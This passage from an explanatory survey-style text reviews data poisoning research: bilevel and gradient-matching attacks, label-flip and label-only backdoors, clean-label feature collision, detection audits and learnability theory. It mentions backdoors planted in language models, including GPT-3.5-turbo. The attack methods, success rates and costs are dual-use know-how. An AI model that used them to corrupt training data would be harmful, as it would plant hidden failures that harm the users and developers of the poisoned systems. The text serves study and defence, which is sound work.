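Anyone could have written the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment without doing any calculation or seeing the model or the rest of the corpus. In many attacks on image classifiers, however, the attacker computes each poisoned image using a particular model and dataset, and the image may have no effect if the victim uses different ones. The criticism that poisoning research assumes attackers know too much applies mainly to these optimised attacks.

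### Optimising through the victim's training

Finding the best poison is a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

choose P to maximise A(θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the training loss (the measure of error that the victim's training reduces), and A is the attacker's objective. A could be the trained model's loss on fresh data in an indiscriminate attack, or the probability of the wrong answer on the target input in a targeted attack.

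To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of A, which gives the effect on A of a small change to each poisoned example. P affects A only through the trained parameters θ\*, so the gradient is a product of two derivatives. The derivative of A with respect to θ\* is easy to compute, but the derivative of θ\* with respect to P is much harder.

The classifier based on class means shows why. Class A has clean examples at 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker adds one at p. The class mean m is the number that minimises

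L = m² + (m − 1)² + (m − 2)² + (m − p)²

The derivative of L with respect to m is 2(4m − 3 − p), which is zero at the minimum. If the attacker raises p by 1, the derivative falls to −2. It rises by 8 for every unit that m increases, so m has to increase by 2/8, or 1/4, to bring it back to zero.

In a neural network, the number 8 becomes the *Hessian* H, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of parameters. Dividing by 8 becomes multiplying by the inverse of this table:

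change in θ\* per unit change in P = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L / ∂θ∂P

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training leads to a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

The attacker can instead follow the training process and work out how each step depends on the poison, a method called *unrolling*. If the victim finds m by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05, each step replaces m with 0.6m + 0.1(3 + p). Raising p by 1 then raises m by 0.1 after one step, by 0.16 after two, and by 0.25, the exact answer, after many. Unrolling avoids the Hessian but requires storing the intermediate results of every step, and a full training run can have 100,000 steps.

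According to Goldblum and colleagues, early attacks targeted models so simple that the attacker could solve the inner problem exactly. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues applied partial unrolling to neural networks, but it used so much memory that they computed one poisoned example at a time. The method failed on deep networks, and they suggested that such networks might resist poisoning better than other models.

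### Two shortcuts for neural networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) got good results by unrolling only two training steps. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate, trains it for two steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, and checks how close it is to giving the target image the wrong label. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images to bring the surrogate closer, and repeats this process 60 times. Poison designed on one surrogate worked only on that surrogate at that stage of its training, so the researchers averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages and restarted each from new random parameters once it had finished training.

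The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. When 1 per cent of the images were poisoned, newly trained networks gave the target the label the attacker wanted in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the classes involved. Computing 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method called gradient matching. Suppose the attacker could simply add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. Training on it would push the parameters in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. Anyone checking the labels could spot that example, so the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images until they push the parameters in nearly the same direction. If g_target is the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target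 and g_poison the gradient of the loss on the poison, a training step with learning rate α on the poison has this effect:

change in target loss ≈ −α · (g_target · g_poison)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. When it is positive, the victim's attempts to reduce the training loss also make the wrong answer the attacker wants more likely.

The attacker matches the gradients at the parameters of a single trained surrogate, but the victim's parameters change during training, so the match is not guaranteed to last. However, when the researchers measured the alignment while training a poisoned ResNet-18, the average stayed positive throughout.

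Gradient matching needs no unrolling and processes only the poisoned images, which makes it practical for large datasets. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the method of Huang and colleagues would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Their own gradient-matching attack took less than four GPU-hours. It succeeded on 80 per cent of newly trained ResNet-18 models with 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned.

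Researchers have since adapted the bilevel approach to other tasks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one attack that alters vehicle trajectories to mislead self-driving systems and another that optimises where to place a backdoor's trigger.

### Raising the error on all inputs

In the attack from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the attacker first chooses a bad model they want the victim to end up with, for example by training one on mislabelled data. They then build the poison one example at a time. At each step, they train a model on the data so far and add the example that the bad model fits better than the trained model by the widest margin. For convex models, whose loss has no misleading local minima, the paper proves that the victim's model gets arbitrarily close to the bad one as the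 attacker adds examples.

A second proof gives a minimum number of poisoned examples. The victim's training will produce the bad model only if no alternative has a lower total loss. Suppose some alternative's loss on the clean data is lower than the bad model's by G, and no single poisoned example can reduce that gap by more than M. The attacker then needs at least G / M poisoned examples (the full formula also accounts for regularisation, a penalty on large parameters). G is a sum over the clean examples, so it grows with the training set. This fits Kearns and Li's result that indiscriminate attacks need a share of the data.

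In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) return to the inverse Hessian. They never compute the full matrix, because the gradient requires only its product with one vector, which an iterative method can approximate. They also train a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, thousands at a time. The poisoned images keep their correct labels.

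Both papers give the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data, but the table converts it to a percentage of the whole training set. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Source | Victim's model | Data | Poisoning rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues | Linear support vector machine | MNIST, 1s and 7s | 4.8% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| | | | 13.0% | 98.9% | 88.6% |
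| | | | 23.1% | 98.9% | 84.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Logistic regression | MNIST, all digits | 2.9% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| | Three-layer network | | 2.9% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| | Small convolutional network | | 2.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| | Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| | ResNet-18 | | 2.9% | 95.0% | 89.4% |

The attack on ResNet-18 roughly doubled its error, from about 5 to 10.6 per cent. Against the convolutional network on MNIST, the new method lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points in 75 hours, while the earlier method of Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered it by 0.09 points in 2,153 hours.

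Cinà and colleagues wrote in the same year that it was unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice. These results only partly settle the question, because the images are small and the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues hoped for accuracy losses far larger than the poisoning rate, and still found that attacking large models and datasets took a lot of computation.

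### When the attacker's information is wrong

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) measured how much four well-known attacks depended on their original test conditions. They reproduced each attack in a setting close to the original, then changed one part of the set-up at a time, with 100 trials for most measurements. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, are targeted attacks that make the poison resemble the target in the model's internal representation. The other two are backdoors that use optimised images with correct labels.

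| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common training practice | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Pretraining on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

"Common training practice" means that the victim rescales the images, randomly crops and mirrors them during training (*data augmentation*), and uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for image classifiers. The 12 per cent figure for convex polytope comes from the detailed results, but the main text gives 19 per cent. The clean-label backdoor's figure stays at 86 per cent in the fourth row because its original test already used different architectures for the attacker and the victim.

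#### Architecture

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can design the poison on several surrogate models at once. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 250 poisoned images among 2,500, using several surrogates raised the success rate of feature collision against unfamiliar architectures from 17 to 69 per cent. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, poison designed on ResNet-18 worked on only 8 per cent of models using VGG11, an older architecture, but poison designed on a mixture of surrogates that included VGG11 worked on 35 per cent.

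How well poison transfers also depends on the surrogate model. Huang and colleagues found that poison designed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on two other architectures, while poison designed on VGG13 transferred much less well to ResNet20. Not knowing the victim's architecture is therefore a smaller obstacle when the victim is likely to use one of a few popular designs than when the design is unusual.

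#### Training settings

The attacker can also prepare for data augmentation. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded every time when neither side used augmentation. When only the victim used it, the success rate fell to 32.5 per cent. It rose to 91 per cent when the attacker also cropped and mirrored the images while designing the poison. The attacker needed to know only that the victim was likely to crop images, not which random crops the victim would make.

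Some details are harder to prepare for, such as a neural network's starting parameters. When Suya and colleagues first tried their method on a small neural network, accuracy on the digits under attack fell by less than 2 per cent, even with more than half as much poison as clean data. They got it to work by restricting the poison to mislabelled real digits and giving the attacker the victim's exact starting parameters. Without those parameters, the attack was weaker and its results varied widely, although it still did better than random label flips.

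#### Training data

Huang and colleagues run their unrolled steps on the whole training set, so the attacker needs a copy of it. Gradient matching requires only the poisoned images and a trained surrogate. But in the main experiments, the surrogate was trained on the same public dataset as the victim, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who has to collect similar data independently.

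In the original transfer learning experiments, the victim fine-tuned the model on data it had already seen in pretraining, which is unusual in practice. Using separate datasets weakened three of the attacks but raised the success rate of convex polytope to 100 per cent.

An attack's success rate also depends on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the set from 500 to 50,000 images while keeping the poisoning rate at 1 per cent. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6 to 92 per cent. An attack that works on a small sample may therefore fail on the full dataset, or the reverse.

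#### The test input

In a targeted attack of this kind, the attacker picks one exact image in advance and designs the poison for it. Mirroring that image reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 7 per cent and that of convex polytope from 88 to 40. A new photograph of the same object would usually differ in angle, lighting and background, which are larger changes than a reflection. An attacker who uploads their own file knows the exact input, but one who wants a camera to misidentify their car can't know in advance which picture the camera will take.

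#### Tests on a hidden model

Both groups behind the shortcuts also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training settings. Huang and colleagues trained 20 models on it and succeeded in more than 15 per cent of cases with 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues tried one target on ImageNet and succeeded in one run out of five. Although the model was hidden from them, the researchers chose the target image and uploaded the whole dataset themselves.

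To allow fairer comparisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a benchmark with fixed rules. An attacker could alter 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the victim trained from scratch. Gradient matching, the newest attack tested, succeeded in 26 per cent of trials, averaged over three architectures. None of the other five attacks reached 3 per cent. These results describe the methods of 2020 and 2021.

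### Backdoors that need little knowledge

Simple backdoors avoid most of these difficulties because the attacker doesn't design the poison for a particular model. The method for creating the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size Souly and colleagues tried, and they planted another backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo without access to its parameters.

The simple score model, s = a + v·t, suggests why a backdoor attacker needs to know little about the victim's model. A poisoned example raises v, the effect of the trigger, whatever the model's other parameters are. The attacker needs a trigger that is rare in the clean data, but no surrogate model or gradients. Geiping and colleagues note a trade-off in that a backdoor works on inputs the attacker has never seen, but the attacker must be able to insert the trigger into them later.

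The clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors did depend on the victim's settings, so the attacker needed to know more about them. This was partly because the backdoors were designed to be hard to notice, with poisoned images that looked natural and had correct labels. The attacker used a surrogate model to compute changes to the images that would still teach the victim's model the trigger. Even small choices could greatly affect the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clean-label backdoor the hidden-trigger attack's trigger pattern, its success rate fell from 86 to 2 per cent.

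Even with a simple backdoor, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim can't be sure of success. The learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples it took to attack GPT-3.5-turbo, and the triggerless attack by Sun and colleagues worked far better when the victim used LoRA than when the victim updated all parameters. The attacker can write the poison without knowing these settings, but may have to add more of it in case they are unfavourable.

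### Does full knowledge give the worst case?

Suya and colleagues concede that an attacker with full knowledge may be unrealistic. They assume one anyway because it lets them focus on a single aspect of poisoning, and because many earlier papers do the same. A more general argument for the assumption is that it gives the worst case a defender may face. This is true of the best possible attack, because a fully informed attacker can ignore any of their information and so do at least as well as someone who knows less. A defence that withstands the fully informed attacker's best attack would therefore withstand the less informed attacker too.

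The attacks that researchers run are not the best possible ones, though, because they come from approximate methods that can get stuck on poor solutions. Lu and colleagues tested how well their poison transferred between models. Poison designed for logistic regression, with full knowledge of the model, lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points, while poison designed on a convolutional network lowered the logistic regression model's accuracy by 3.22 points. The fully informed attack therefore can't have been the worst case.

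A later attack can also do more damage than an earlier one when both attackers have the same knowledge. In one comparison, both attackers knew the training data and the model, and the poisoning rate was 23.1 per cent. One of the strongest earlier attacks left a support vector machine on MNIST with an accuracy of 92.9 per cent, while the method of Suya and colleagues left it with 84.3 per cent. A defender who had relied on the earlier attack would have expected less than half the damage.

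A mathematical limit avoids this problem only for the exact claim it covers. In one test, Suya and colleagues used 5,458 poisoned examples to bring accuracy on the MNIST digits down to about 90 per cent, and their formula showed that reaching that particular model takes at least 3,850. But when they chose a different bad model with almost the same accuracy as the original target, 2,432 examples brought the victim's model close to it. Because the limit covered only one model, it did not rule out reaching a similar error rate with fewer examples. A guarantee for the defender has to cover every model the attacker might aim for.

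Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge can also make an attack look too strong. A cautious defender should assume that the attacker knows the dataset and architecture, because many victims use public datasets and standard architectures, and an insider may know the rest. But the victim can draw the model's random starting parameters after the poison is in place, and no outsider can learn them in advance. An attack that works only with those parameters is therefore of little use for judging the risk, unless the attacker also controls the training run.

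## Attacks that change labels and attacks that leave them correct

An attacker can plant a simple backdoor without knowing the victim's model, but the usual method requires false labels. To make a classifier see trucks as deer, for example, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Published attacks differ in who writes the labels:

- The attacker supplies both inputs and labels, like a contractor who delivers a finished dataset.
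- The attacker supplies only labels. Crowd workers who annotate someone else's images are in this position, and so is the publisher of a model whose answers another developer uses as training labels.
- The attacker supplies only inputs, and an honest person labels them. This describes someone who posts altered photographs online and waits for others to collect and annotate them.

An attacker who controls both the training inputs and their labels can add the target input with the wrong label. Gradient matching imitates the effect of training on that example. According to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), one such example is enough to make the model misclassify the target.

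### Flipping labels

The simplest label-flip attack changes the labels of randomly chosen examples. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) applied it to eight types of malware detector, flipping first 10 and then 20 per cent of the labels in each class without using knowledge of the models.

Flipping labels at random wastes most of the attacker's effort. If a fifth of the labels are false, about four fifths of the examples resembling any common file still carry the true label, so a learner that follows the majority classifies the file correctly. A learner that copies the label of the single most similar file would be wrong about a fifth of the time. Flips aimed at one input are far more efficient. If a detector classifies a file by majority vote among the five most similar files, and all five have the same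 true label, three flips change the result however large the dataset is, but only an attacker who labels those files can make them.

### A backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model using only false labels on unaltered training images. Researchers had generally believed that the attacker had to alter the images, because otherwise the trigger would never appear in the training data.

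A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose a logistic regression model estimates the probability q that an image x shows a deer. The label y is 1 for a deer and 0 for anything else. A training step changes the model's weights by

learning rate × (y − q) × x

Changing y from 0 to 1 adds the learning rate times x to this step. If the attacker flips many labels, the extra terms form a weighted sum of the images. When that sum resembles the trigger, the trigger will raise the deer score, even though none of the images contains it.

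Jha and colleagues tried the obvious version of this idea and flipped the images whose pixels correlated most with the trigger. Against a neural network, this worked no better than labelling random trucks as deer. Their own method, FLIP, chooses the labels in three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on a copy of the data that contains triggered, mislabelled images, and saves their parameters at intervals.
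2. From a saved set of parameters θ, the attacker takes two alternative training steps. One uses the expert's batch and leads to θ′. The other uses the same batch without triggers and with adjustable labels, and leads to φ. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce ‖θ′ − φ‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖², which is zero when the two steps have the same effect.
3. The adjusted labels are probabilities, such as 60 per cent deer and 40 per cent truck. The attacker picks the images for which a wrong class leads the right one by most, and gives them that wrong class as their label.

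The table shows the attack success rate for different numbers of flipped labels. The "wave" trigger is faint stripes across the whole image, the "corners" trigger is a small patch in each corner, and the "pixels" trigger changes three pixels. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are image collections with more classes than CIFAR-10.

| Data | Network | Trigger | 150 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
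|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 12.4% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| | | Corners | 28.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| | | Pixels | 3.3% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| | ResNet-18 | Wave | 13.1% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| | VGG-19 | Wave | 2.3% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 8.2% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Wave | 10.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

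The 1,000 flipped labels in the first row are 2 per cent of the total, and flipping them lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 92.4 to 90.7 per cent. The attack is much weaker with the pixel trigger, and on Tiny-ImageNet its success rate levels off at just over half.

These tests assume that the attacker knows the training images and the victim's architecture. Knowing the images matters more, and the attack weakened gradually as the share the attacker knew fell. Labels designed on ResNet-32 achieved 98 per cent success on ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips, higher than the 82.4 per cent in the table. When the victim instead fine-tuned the last layer of a large pretrained network, success was 40 per cent.

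That could be an obstacle for crowd workers, who see and label only part of a dataset. Suppose a colluding group does 10 per cent of the labelling on 50,000 images. If each image gets one label, the group decides the labels of 5,000 images. If each image gets three labels and the majority wins, the group has a majority on only 2.8 per cent of images, or about 1,400, so it can't make most of the flips it wants.

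The publisher of a model doesn't face this limit. In *knowledge distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on clean images, using the outputs of an existing "teacher" model as labels. Developers had regarded this as a defence, because a student that never sees the trigger shouldn't learn what it does. The defence works against an ordinary backdoored teacher. In one test by Jha and colleagues, the teacher's backdoor worked 99.9 per cent of the time and the student's only 0.2 per cent. But when they replaced the teacher's outputs with probabilities computed by FLIP, the backdoor passed to the student. This attack is stronger than flipping because the attacker labels every image and doesn't have to round the probabilities to a single class.

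### Finding the flipped labels

A person who rechecked every label would catch a truck labelled "deer". To save that work, defenders use software to flag suspicious examples. Many of these defences look for anomalies in the internal representation of a model trained on the poisoned data, but that model has already learned to fit the false labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this affects detection.

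They reproduced FLIP with 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. Then they changed only the model that determined which images counted as neighbours. For an attack that makes dogs look like cats to the classifier, they measured the probability that a flipped example scores higher than an honest one:

- 0.546 with the poisoned model, where guessing would give 0.5
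- 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels
- 0.995 with the victim's architecture trained on correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

A good ranking of suspicious images does not guarantee a safe model, so the researchers also deleted those images and retrained the victim model. The best method compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class. Deleting about 6 per cent of the training set cut the success rate of the truck-to-deer attack from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent, but that of the dog-to-cat attack only from 94.7 to 24.3 per cent. With SPECTRE, an earlier defence that uses the poisoned model, the dog-to-cat attack still succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time after a fifth of each class was deleted.

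Dey and Islam attribute the difference to how similar the classes look. For 265 dog images, at least half of the nearest neighbours are cats, so the label "cat" would not stand out. No truck image has that many deer among its neighbours. About a quarter of the attack also survived on two other pairs of similar classes, but they tested only one pair, truck-to-deer, in which no image has that many neighbours from the target class.

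An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can avoid it, but only by giving up the most effective flips. On the dog-to-cat task, the best audit caught only 1.4 per cent of this attacker's flips. With the audit in place, the attack succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, and the deletions accounted for only 4 to 5 points of the drop in success. The attacker in this test chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the attack around the audit, so a better attack may exist.

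### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker who can't falsify labels could put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's training images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

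The formula for the training step suggests why. For a correctly labelled bird, y is 1, so the step is proportional to 1 − q, where q is now the probability of "bird". Once the model can recognise the bird without the trigger, q is close to 1 and the model learns little about the trigger from the example. At q = 0.99, the step is a ninetieth as large as at q = 0.1.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. Their more effective method takes a separately trained model and finds the small change to the image that most increases that model's loss:

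x′ = the image that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker then adds the trigger and leaves the correct label unchanged. The researchers set ε to 300, measured across all 3,072 numbers in an image on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a typical change of about 5 per number. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the classes.

The altered image must still show something recognisable. In another test, a little random noise made the attack stronger, but heavy noise made it weaker. The researchers suggest that a model trained on featureless images learns to rely on the trigger only when an image has no other useful features, but the attacker needs the trigger to work on a clear picture of a truck.

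They also made the trigger faint during training, and repeated it in all four corners so that cropping or mirroring could not remove it. This version worked well with at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6 per cent of the training set. The attacker could use a fully visible trigger after training, and this raised the success rate to almost 100 per cent wherever the faint trigger's rate had exceeded 20 per cent.

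Data augmentation strengthened this four-corner version, but the clean-label backdoor that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested almost stopped working under common training practice. The trigger's position may explain part of the difference, since Turner and colleagues' original trigger, in only one corner, also failed with augmentation.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues designed a clean-label attack that needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a *target* t, such as a particular picture of a fish, and a *base* image b from the class they want the model to confuse it with, such as a dog. They then compute a poisoned image p:

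p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space, and the second keeps it close to the base in input space, so that a labeller still sees a dog. A larger β makes the poison look more like the base but match the target's features less closely.

Both terms can be small because a network's features may change a lot when the input changes in ways people barely notice. Suppose an input has two numbers and the network computes one feature, f = 20x₁ + x₂. The base is (0, 0), with feature 0, and the target is (0, 10), with feature 10. For β = 1, the best poison is about (0.50, 0.02). It is half a unit from the base and almost ten from the target, but its feature is 9.98. For β = 400, the best poison is a quarter of a unit from the base and its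 feature is about 5.

#### Why fine-tuning is easier to attack

If the victim freezes f, a last layer that learns to classify the poison as a dog will usually classify the target as a dog too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with 900 images each of dogs and fish as clean training data. They attacked 1,099 different targets, using one poisoned image each time, and every attack succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 per cent on average.

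The last layer in this experiment has 2,048 weights and is trained on only 1,801 examples, so it can fit all of them exactly, including the poison. The researchers say that 100 per cent success is not generally possible. With a much larger clean dataset, the last layer might not be able to fit the poison without misclassifying clean examples.

If the victim also retrains f, the network can fit the poison by changing f. In the example with two numbers, it can reduce the weight on x₁ from 20 to 0, which lowers the poison's feature from 9.98 to 0.02 and leaves the target's at 10. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. After the network was trained on one poisoned frog image, that image was back among the other frogs in feature space, and the target, an aeroplane, was still among the aeroplanes.

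The attackers made this harder for the network by using about 50 poisoned images based on different pictures and blending a copy of the target into each at 30 per cent opacity. About 60 per cent of attempts to pass off a bird as a dog succeeded. When the targets were aeroplanes, the success rate was 53 per cent for randomly chosen images and 70 per cent for unusual ones that were already hard for the network to classify.

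The paper calls this "end-to-end training", but the network started from pretrained parameters and the victim updated them with a very low learning rate. Training from scratch is harder to attack because there is no existing f under which the poison and target can collide. Goldblum and colleagues also judge feature collision most effective against fine-tuning.

#### Surrounding the target

Instead of placing one image on top of the target in feature space, an attacker can surround the target with several. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of poisoned images p₁ to pₖ, with positive weights c₁ to cₖ that add up to 1. A linear last layer gives an input the score w · f(x) + r and calls it a dog if the score is positive. Then

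score of the target = c₁ × score of p₁ + … + cₖ × score of pₖ

If the last layer correctly classifies all the poisoned images as dogs, every score on the right is positive, so the layer must classify the target as a dog too. This argument holds however the victim trains the last layer, but it assumes that the victim uses the f the attacker planned for. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that networks differ in the features they compute, which is why using several surrogates helps.

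### Would a labeller notice?

Calling an attack "clean-label" implies both that a person checking an image would give it the intended label and that they wouldn't notice the alteration. Goldblum's group objects that many "clean" images are visibly corrupted, which mainly challenges the second claim. A labeller may still label a frog "frog" when a faint aeroplane is visible across it, but a careful one could also report the image.

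The objection is weaker for attacks on a frozen network. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their dog-and-fish attack without changing any colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 255, which a person is very unlikely to see, and it still succeeded every time. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed the 30 per cent overlay. The researchers write that a labeller would almost certainly still call these small pictures frogs, and that the overlay becomes noticeable at 50 per cent. They expect few images to raise suspicion if the labeller doesn't know the target or see the poisoned images side by side.

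Turner and colleagues limited the size of their alterations because larger ones made the labels less plausible, and they chose the limit by looking at examples. In both papers, the evidence that the images look clean is the researchers' own judgement. They knew what to look for and were not labelling images under normal conditions. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) similarly describes the altered frogs as still looking like frogs to a human observer.

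A better test would mix poisoned and clean images, give them to labellers who don't know about the attack, and count both wrong labels and reports of odd images. Even a low detection rate could matter. If labellers independently report 2 per cent of poisoned images, an attack that uses one image goes unnoticed 98 per cent of the time, but an attack that uses 50 goes unnoticed only 36 per cent of the time. Labellers will also report some clean images, though, and if they report 1 per cent of them, a dataset of 50,000 produces about 500 false alarms. A single correct report could easily get lost among these.

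An image can also have more than one correct label. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants a system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. The label "Alice" would still be correct, so a labeller would have no reason to change it.

### What correct labels can guarantee

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies in theory whether any learner could resist all clean-label attacks, whereas experiments test particular ones. In its model, the attacker knows the true rule, the honest training examples and the test input, and can add any number of correctly labeled examples. An input is *attackable* if some such addition makes the learner misclassify it. The *attackable rate* is the probability that a random test input is attackable. A class of rules is *robustly learnable* if some learner can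 bring this rate as low as desired, with high probability, given enough honest data.

In this setting, correct labels largely prevent indiscriminate attacks. A learner that chooses a rule from the class that fits all its training data has also fit the m honest examples. Any rule in the class that fits those examples has an error of at most roughly d/m, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The attacker cannot raise the average error above this level, however many correctly labeled examples they add.

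The attacker may still be able to choose where the errors occur. In the classifier with six clean examples, the largest A is 2 and the smallest B is 8, so a threshold that fits the data must lie between them. Adding correctly labeled examples can move the threshold only within this gap, which includes the attacker's target, 7. More clean examples would narrow the gap and leave few inputs to attack.

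#### The same rules with a good and a bad learner

Any learner that fits the data is safe when the rules are thresholds, but when they are intervals, safety depends on the learner. Suppose each rule labels inputs positive inside some interval between 0 and 1 and negative outside it, and the correct label for every input is negative.

- One learner returns the smallest interval that fits the data. It sees no positive examples and calls everything negative, so no input is attackable.
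- Another returns the largest interval that fits, which is the widest gap between negative examples. The attacker fills all the other gaps with correctly labelled negatives until the gap around the target is the widest. Every input that isn't in the training set is attackable, although the learner's average error is small.

The first strategy works for all *intersection-closed* classes, in which the overlap of any two regions is also in the class. The learner returns the smallest region that contains all the positive examples. This region always lies inside the true one, so correct examples can only enlarge it towards the truth. To keep the attackable rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

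m = (21d + 16 ln(3/δ)) / ε

honest examples. Intervals have d = 2. For an attackable rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability, about 10,750 honest examples are enough, even against an attacker who adds billions. Blum and colleagues also prove that classes with a VC dimension of 1 and unions of a limited number of intervals are robustly learnable.

#### Why linear classifiers fail

Linear classifiers with two or more inputs are not robustly learnable. The proof is easiest to picture on a sphere, which a flat boundary cuts in a circle. Suppose all honest data lies on this circle and is labeled "positive", while points just outside the circle on one side are negative.

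The attacker chooses a target on the circle and draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that point. They then add as many points from the second circle as there are honest examples. These points are negative, so their labels are correct. The training data then contains two circles of the same size with opposite labels. The learner can't determine from this data whether the first circle is honest and the second was added, which makes the target positive, or the reverse, which makes it negative. Any prediction for the target is wrong in one of the two cases, and more honest data doesn't help because it only fills in the circles. Kearns and Li's proof also relied on two possible truths that produce the same data, but their attacker had to falsify labels.

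This construction puts honest data exactly on the boundary. If there is a margin between the data and the boundary, linear classifiers become robustly learnable, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs n. For a margin of 1/8 and n above 256, there are datasets on which every learner needs more than

e^((n − 1)/128) / (192ε)

honest examples. With 2,048 inputs, as in the last layer of InceptionV3, and an attackable rate of 1 per cent, this is about 4.6 million. A support vector machine can need more than a million even when the attacker adds only one point. These are worst cases and don't predict the result on dogs and fish, but they suggest that the success of a single poisoned image there need not be a peculiarity of neural networks.

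#### Attackers with a limited budget

If the attacker can add at most t examples, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes robustly learnable. The learner splits the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. For t = 10 there are 101 models, so at least 51 must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. At most 10 of those were trained on poisoned blocks, so the attacker can succeed only on inputs that at least 41 models trained on clean blocks also get wrong.

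The learner needs about dt/ε honest examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some classes need nearly that many with any method. The attackable rate is therefore roughly d × t/m, so it depends on the ratio of poisoned to honest examples. Blum and colleagues note that the same learner also works when the attacker's labels are false. So in the worst case, correct labels don't make learning fundamentally easier against an attacker with a limited budget, although they can help for particular classes or learners.

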